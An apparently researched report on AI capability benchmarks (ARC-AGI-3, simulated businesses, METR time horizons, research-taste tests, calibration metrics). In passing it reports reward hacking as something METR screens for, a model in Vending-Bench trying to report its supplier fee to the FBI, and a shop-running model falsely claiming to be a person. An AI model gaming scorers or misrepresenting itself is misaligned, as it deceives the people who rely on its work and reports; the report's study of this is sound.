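| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

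ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum effort, so Claude Opus 5's 30% score may understate what it could do.

In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a very large increase for two models released less than two months apart. News coverage often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that those two scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had published the comparison itself.

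In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. The model scored 96.7% with effort set to none, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Access to its earlier work apparently mattered most to the model's performance.

The harness used for the November scores is only partly clear. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either harness. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter run. The harness for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is unknown, so their scores shouldn't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 30% to measure how much the models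 improved.

High scores are also far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, with 83.9%, but got 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness could again explain some of the gap between the two models' ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

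GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Others recorded the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and which point on the screen operated which control. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. In a separate test that allowed code, the model built small software libraries. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added combat rules and patrol movements, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on screen.

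In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

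Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was pleased to see one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the central question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges similar limits in its own benchmark. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Their mechanics and goals are also closed-ended, so a player has to find the goal but can count on the designer having set one. Within those limits, the complaint made in the spring that models can't work out an unfamiliar world is out of date.

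### Running a shop

A puzzle game gives fairly quick feedback. Simulated businesses test whether a model can pursue the known goal of making money for months of simulated time, while its early decisions shape its later ones.

Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average on the second version of the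 benchmark, which simulates a year of business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and once claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better record-keeping and fixed procedures mostly stopped losing money. They were still gullible, and were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids trading in onion futures.

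Unlike most of the simulations, the real shop had customers who enjoyed trying to fool the model. Its losses are therefore a poor estimate of how the model would have done with ordinary shoppers, though many real businesses deal with people who have worse motives.

### Running a company for a year

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a model the chief executive of a simulated start-up with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. Each turn, the model can accept contracts, assign staff and move the clock forward. Finishing a contract builds the client's trust, which can halve the work needed on that client's later contracts. Finishing a contract also raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so a company that takes on many poorly paid jobs will eventually be unable to pay its staff.

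About a third of the clients are traps. They offer attractive fees, but once the model accepts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The model can see only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad of its own notes, so it will lose the record of which clients cheated it unless it writes that down.

He and colleagues ran twelve models three times each. Only three reliably grew the starting money: Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with a little over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more PDDL tasks than a competition-winning planner, went bankrupt in two of its three runs and wrote almost nothing on its scratchpad. Three runs are not many, but the difference between Gemini's results on the two tests is a good reason not to treat planning as one ability.

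The traps caused 47% of bankruptcies. They weren't especially well hidden, because the model could check each client's record of successes and failures, and its instructions told it to. In two-thirds of runs, the notes never named a client to avoid.

Other models wrote sound notes and then ignored them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left, and later, with six days left, accepted work from a client whose jobs had always failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule to take one task at a time, and on the next turn accepted four. He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. The test partly explains Sonnet's lapse, since every model's instructions included the line "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible" on every turn.

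### Twenty years of football

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) is the newest of these tests and much longer. It gave each of 15 models a fictional football club to run for 20 simulated years. The model buys players, negotiates contracts and invests in facilities, and the club's board can fire it. It never sees players' true abilities. Each of the 340 to 400 decision points starts a new conversation, so the model can carry its plans forward only by writing them in a notebook. A program computes the score from trophies and the club's value.

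All 15 models lasted the full 20 years. Claude Fable 5 did best, averaging 90.94 over three runs. A script that could read the hidden abilities scored 95.54, and a sensible hand-written strategy without that access scored 17.05. Of six people playing for the first time, four were permanently fired, and the best scored 74.64, about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash near the bottom of the table. Results from beginners are weak evidence of what a skilled human manager could do.

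Early results predicted later ones poorly. In one of the three simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished twelfth. A five-year version of the benchmark would have ranked the models quite differently.

The models were worst at learning prices. A seller accepts any bid above a hidden threshold, and each rejected bid raises the threshold. The typical model needed 30 offers for every player it signed, while Claude Fable 5 needed nine. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, wrote something similar in year 19, and finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building facilities in year 19, too late for them to pay off.

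Wang and colleagues found that higher-scoring models cut slow investments near the end, kept less cash idle and renewed contracts earlier. The rank correlations with the final score were −0.58 for late investment, −0.50 for idle cash and +0.45 for early renewal. With only 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 in absolute value to pass the usual significance test, so the last two are suggestive at best. The scoring formula also counts cash above a certain level at 30% of its value, so some of the link between idle cash and low scores comes from the formula itself.

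All 15 models then competed for the same players in one league. Claude Fable 5 won again, with a score of 76.26, but ten different models took the title at least once, and the reigning champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons. Kimi K2.6, which came second when it played alone, came ninth. This was a single run, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight. Still, a strategy that worked against fixed opponents was much less effective against opponents that responded to it.

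### Whether practice helps

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested in July whether models improve at a game by replaying it, as people usually do. The game was Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based adventure. Models received the rulebook and played the opening part up to 30 times. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes.

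GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no sign of improvement, and their scores stayed far below an expert human's score of about 20 out of 21. The main cause was poor control of "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none remain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

They also experimented very little. The choice of deck can double the maximum score, and most of the playthroughs were reserved for learning, so it made sense to try many decks. In some cases a model used the same type of deck every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through runs 21 to 24, its last chances to practise, to reach the runs that counted.

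Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 points. It has since written a more detailed guide that had a larger effect, so much of the first result was probably due to the quality of the advice. The expert standard is also weak, because it rests on one player's recollection. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.5 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same period, so the finding may not hold for the models of December 2026. The ARC games can't show whether it does, because they test whether a model learns within one game, not whether it compares whole playthroughs and changes its approach.

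### How small errors add up

A common argument holds that AI agents fail at long tasks because small error rates compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. It then completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one reason time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, can grow quickly.

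The formula fails when an agent can correct itself, because a mistake then delays the task instead of ending it. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If it repairs half, the chance is about 61%. The football managers all reached year 20 despite overpaying, missing bargains and letting contracts run down, because the game let them recover from most of these mistakes.

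Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Chen and colleagues treat independent errors as a useful starting assumption that often doesn't hold for real agents. Coding agents' failures tend to cluster at particular stages of a task, and measurable signs of trouble appear before the failure. Vending-Bench runs mostly went either well or disastrously. The disasters showed no clear connection with the model's context window filling up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

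Predicting an agent's performance on long tasks from a short test requires knowing when its failures tend to occur. A hypothetical agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes 100 steps 37% of the time. So does one that fails early in 63% of its runs and otherwise makes no mistakes. At 200 steps, the first agent's success rate falls to 13%, while the second's stays at 37%.

To correct itself, an agent must also be able to see its errors. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong prediction shows up on the next screen. In YC-Bench, a bad client becomes obvious only after a missed deadline. In FM-Bench, neglecting a youth academy may take years to hurt results, and by then many other decisions could be the cause.

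## Testing judgement when feedback is slow or missing

A research director who picks one project over another may never find out whether it was the right choice, whereas the manager of a simulated football club eventually learns how the club did. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and methods will prove worthwhile.

Programs can't grade judgement when feedback is slow or missing, so evaluators rely on experts' ratings, experts' choices between pairs of options, and records of real work that people gave to an AI system. Most of this evidence indicates that models are worse at judgement than at coding, but it's hard to say how much worse.

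### What replaces the answer key

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff rate the designs. This method works for anything an expert can read and assess. But experts are expensive, so samples tend to be small, and one expert may give a 6 out of 10 to work that another would give an 8.

Asking for a choice between two options avoids the problem of scales, but experts still disagree, which limits how high a score can go. Suppose two experts each identify the better of two proposals 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on about 75.7% of pairs and both wrong on about 1.7%, so they agree on about 77.4%. Even a perfect judge would match either expert's choices only 87% of the time. Experts can also make the same mistake, and if a whole field undervalues an idea, a model that recognises its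 worth loses marks.

Records of real work contain no artificial tasks, but the tasks are not a random sample, because researchers hand over the jobs they expect an agent to manage and change what they hand over as they learn. Someone also has to judge afterwards whether each job succeeded. OpenAI does this with what it calls an agentic classifier, so it is using AI to assess its own models' work for its own staff.

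Outside evaluators also depend on developers. METR (2026) wrote its November summary of Claude Mythos 5.2's abilities under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's best-known measurements use tasks with an answer key, and many claims that models' judgement lags are based on comparisons with these measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

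METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that each agent gets six runs at every task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job.

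METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of b. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour.

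The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and METR thinks someone already familiar with the work would be quicker.

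The figures are least reliable for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The figures also depend on which tasks are included, and the change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor, so the ratios between models and the doubling time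 stay the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible exception, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Those people would have finished sooner, making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would then be faster than METR's estimate.

However, a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for a model. It found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

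### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. METR's original estimate was seven months for models from 2019 to 2025, and Time Horizon 1.1 later put it at 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023.

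The update also adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

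Yet the same summary reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings may be compatible if the bar is something like basic competence, while "useful" means that METR, whose staff design evaluations for a living, would want to run the result. Either way, models have improved at this task but do not yet seem to do it well enough to help experts.

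The philosophical task resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on this dataset as part of an evaluation of how much the model might speed up AI research. Scoring arguments is a reasonable stand-in for one part of research, since much early work on a problem is deciding which arguments are sound before anyone can run an experiment.

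In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the limits of the model's abilities. METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research task called Sunlight, in which an agent does research and writes a report.

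METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" gives only two points on a rough scale, and raters' standards may shift as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them.

### Choosing between safety proposals

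*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research taste more directly. It gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared each model's choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is only weak evidence that it had any taste, but it is clearly below the human estimate of 77%. On these figures, the model's score was about a third of the way from chance (50%) to the human estimate.

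In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. That score was only slightly under 50%, which could easily be bad luck. The more important result is that the newer models showed no sign of progress, even though they are much stronger at mathematics and coding.

A low score on TASTE may also reflect disagreement about what makes safety research valuable. AI safety is a young field, and nobody yet knows which of its research programmes will work. Experts may favour a proposal because it suits their view of the problem, or reject one because they know of an unpublished attempt that failed. A model could lose marks for lacking that knowledge even if it reasons well from the text. Testing with old proposals whose outcomes are known would avoid some of these problems, but a model might remember the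 outcomes from its training data.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published two reports on how its staff use agents. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), sorted agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the total.

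The token-based measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for its replacement takes many thousands of tokens. But according to the report, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The September report also found that, over the preceding six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These rates exclude every task whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. Judgement-heavy tasks are probably overrepresented among those, so the rates may overstate the agents' success.

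The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, which serves finished models to users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

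Researchers changed which jobs they delegated over those months, and that alone could have raised the success rate a lot, even if the models didn't improve. Suppose agents complete 60% of monitoring jobs and 10% of coding jobs throughout. If researchers learn to delegate more monitoring, and it grows from 20% of the work to 70%, overall success rises from 20% to 45%.

OpenAI says its researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would bias the results in the opposite direction by hiding some of the models' improvement. Success rates roughly doubled or better in both length bands, and the models released between March and October were far stronger on other tests. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, but the report doesn't show how much.

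OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are better evidence of the agents' judgement than the success rates. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. The researchers work for the company that makes the agents, but they had no obvious reason to invent the complaints.

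In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating the trend to September gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about twelve and nine minutes.

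The comparison exaggerates the gap. Naam infers the 26.7 hours from scores on an index of other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument.

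The gap is smaller at the 50% level. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours. That is still well below 16 hours, the length beyond which METR's suite had already become unreliable in May. Real work seems much harder for agents than METR's tasks, but probably not a hundred times harder.

### Research speed at Anthropic

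Models are speeding up research even though they judge it so poorly. The best outside evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. The Rundown AI reports that they improved at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

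*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3, and gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wider range covers the values that would not surprise METR, and quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

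Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the twofold threshold, and the interval is wide, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed it.

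The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and better hardware or more staff could account for some of the change. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but the figure relies partly on ratings by Claude.

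Even if the acceleration is real, models could have produced it without good judgement. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, running experiments and fixing infrastructure, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The other half, which includes making all the decisions, takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 55 (50 + 5), so research goes 1.8 times as fast.

The same arithmetic gives a way to test whether judgement is holding research back. In this example, research could never go more than twice as fast, even if AI did the first half instantly. If Anthropic reached four times its old pace because of AI, then AI would have to be speeding up at least three-quarters of the original work, and it would become difficult to argue that it was no help with decisions. (The calculation ignores limits on computing power and assumes that people don't simply make decisions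 faster or more carelessly.)

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against the idea that human decisions are about to become the limit. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how strong that evidence is.

### Whether cheap checking explains the gap

Developers can train a model most easily where a program can reward success, so models should be weakest where success is hard to check. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability improved faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024. It notes that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

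METR has come closest to testing the explanation directly. It scored agents' work holistically instead of with a program, and their performance dropped substantially. Agents that have learned to pass automatic tests should lose marks this way, but so would many people, because their code can pass every test and still be badly documented or awkward to maintain. The drop is strong evidence for the explanation only if people lose fewer marks than agents do.

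METR's other results are also consistent with this. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", and it probably would not have added that qualification if it had seen the same improvement on other tasks.

OpenAI's figures fit less well with the idea that agents do better on work that is easier to check. Inference code is among the easier things in AI research to check, because its output is either right or wrong and anyone can measure its speed. Agents succeeded at a quarter of those tasks. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks on monitoring a training run, which seems to require more judgement because someone has to decide whether an odd result matters. If ease of checking were all that mattered, agents should have done better on the inference code.

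Missing context may explain this better. Inference code has to work with a large internal system, and a newly started agent does not know its quirks as the engineers do, whereas a training run produces numbers in a familiar form. METR designs its tasks to need little prior knowledge so that they are fair to agents and outside contractors. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with the code. This difference could account for much of the gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's results, even on tasks that are easy to check.

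The simulated start-ups in YC-Bench also fit the verifiability explanation poorly. A program computed the final bank balance exactly, yet most models still accepted bad clients or ignored their own notes. The feedback was reliable but slow, and models seem to have trouble with slow feedback during a task as well as in training. A developer could presumably improve a model's score by training it on thousands of simulated companies. If that also made the model better at running real companies, the verifiability explanation would be much more convincing.

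### Whether judgement is improving, only later

Some people expect judgement to follow coding with a delay. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the time horizons differed. If judgement improved as fast as coding, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter than coding's would put judgement about a year behind, and one a hundred times shorter would put it about two years behind.

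The higher ratings for designing evaluations and Codex's part in the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra both support this view. The rise in success on OpenAI's longer tasks also supports it, to the extent that the rise came from better models. That rise would also fit Patel's argument that skill at checkable work carries over to other work.

The rerun of TASTE is evidence against it, and so is Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If judgement doubles every 7.2 months while coding keeps doubling every 3.6, a tenfold gap would grow to about 32-fold within a year, even though judgement would still be improving quickly by any ordinary standard.

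It's too early to say which is happening. Establishing a trend requires giving many models the same test and marking it the same way, and the tests of judgement are too new and too small for that. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a model that scores 60% on a test like TASTE from one that scores 65% would take roughly 1,500 pairs of proposals, assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated. TASTE has only 92 pairs, and experts have to read each one.

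## How to measure whether confidence matches accuracy

Testing a model's confidence is simpler than testing its research taste, because nobody has to judge which of two proposals is better. The evaluator picks questions whose answers are known or soon will be, gets a probability from the model for each, and compares the probabilities with the results. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the questions and deciding what counts as a right answer.

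A model that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident if that answer is wrongly marked as incorrect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked by hand every answer that the marking program had rejected. Of the 26 rejected answers, seven were right. In one case, the official key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. As models make fewer real errors, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the apparent errors.

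### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model answers and adds a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right. The evaluator can also ask in a separate message whether a given answer is true, a method called P(True), or ask for a forecast before the model has tried the task. Forecasts are awkward with reasoning models, because a model could solve the whole task in hidden steps and then "predict" its success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had to switch off the models' reasoning on short coding tasks for this reason in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. *Blind Spots* (2026) takes five forecasts for each task and compares their average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts, which reduces the effect of luck on both the forecast and the measured success rate.

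People often express confidence with words like "probably" rather than numbers like "70%", so an evaluator has to convert the words into numbers to score them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of values for 115 expressions, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite", based on an average of 336 human ratings each. But a model may not use a word as people do. When Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on such words, the models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. A model that consistently used the word in its own sense would look underconfident when scored with the human figure.

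An evaluator can sometimes read the model's next-token probabilities instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the probabilities for the first digit after "0." in the model's stated confidence. If the digits 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the confidence is the weighted average, 0.77. Using the probability of the answer itself is riskier, because it can be low simply when the same answer can be phrased in several ways.

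Few leading models now return token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Claude models never have and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, leaving GPT as the only leading family that does. Even with GPT, access seems to depend on the model and its settings. According to an error message posted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are not available for reasoning models.

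The evaluator can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This works with any model but fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times. The two models they tested made 17 errors in total, and for six of these, all three new answers repeated the mistake.

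These methods can give different results for the same model, so a calibration result reflects both the model and how it was asked for its confidence. When DeepSeek Flash gave its confidence along with its answers, that confidence was close to its accuracy of 91%. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in a second message, its average confidence was only 78%. Rewording the second message moved the model's confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers, which would matter to anyone using that threshold to decide which answers to check.

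### Scoring the probabilities

Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives for question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it turned out to be right and 0 if not. The Brier score over N questions is

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, since every difference is a half.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a model believes it has a chance q of being right and reports p. Its expected score is

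q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated probability affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. A model with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. Without the squaring, exaggerating would give the model a better score, because the expected gap between the stated probability and the outcome is 0.42 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

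Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration more directly. The evaluator sorts the questions into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of questions in bin b, p̄_b is the average probability the model stated for them, and ȳ_b is the share it got right.

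AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. If there are S right answers and F wrong ones, and the right answer has the higher probability in W pairs and the same probability in T pairs, then

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (S × F)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer had a higher probability than every wrong one, while random numbers would score about 0.5. Halving all the probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

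Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show how far the measures can diverge. The first two appeared earlier, in the definition of calibration.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right, always says 99% | 0.098 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 60 right, always says 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60 right, says 99% when right and 90% when wrong | 0.324 | 0.354 | 1 |

The third model has the worst Brier score and ECE, but its confidence is the most useful of the three because anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out all 40 wrong answers.

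The first model has the best Brier score mainly because it gets more questions right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that this distorts many comparisons between models. If two models claim certainty on every question, the more accurate one gets the better Brier score and ECE even though their confidence is equally uninformative. One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. After such corrections, the model with the better raw scores often no longer looked better calibrated.

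### One hundred open conjectures

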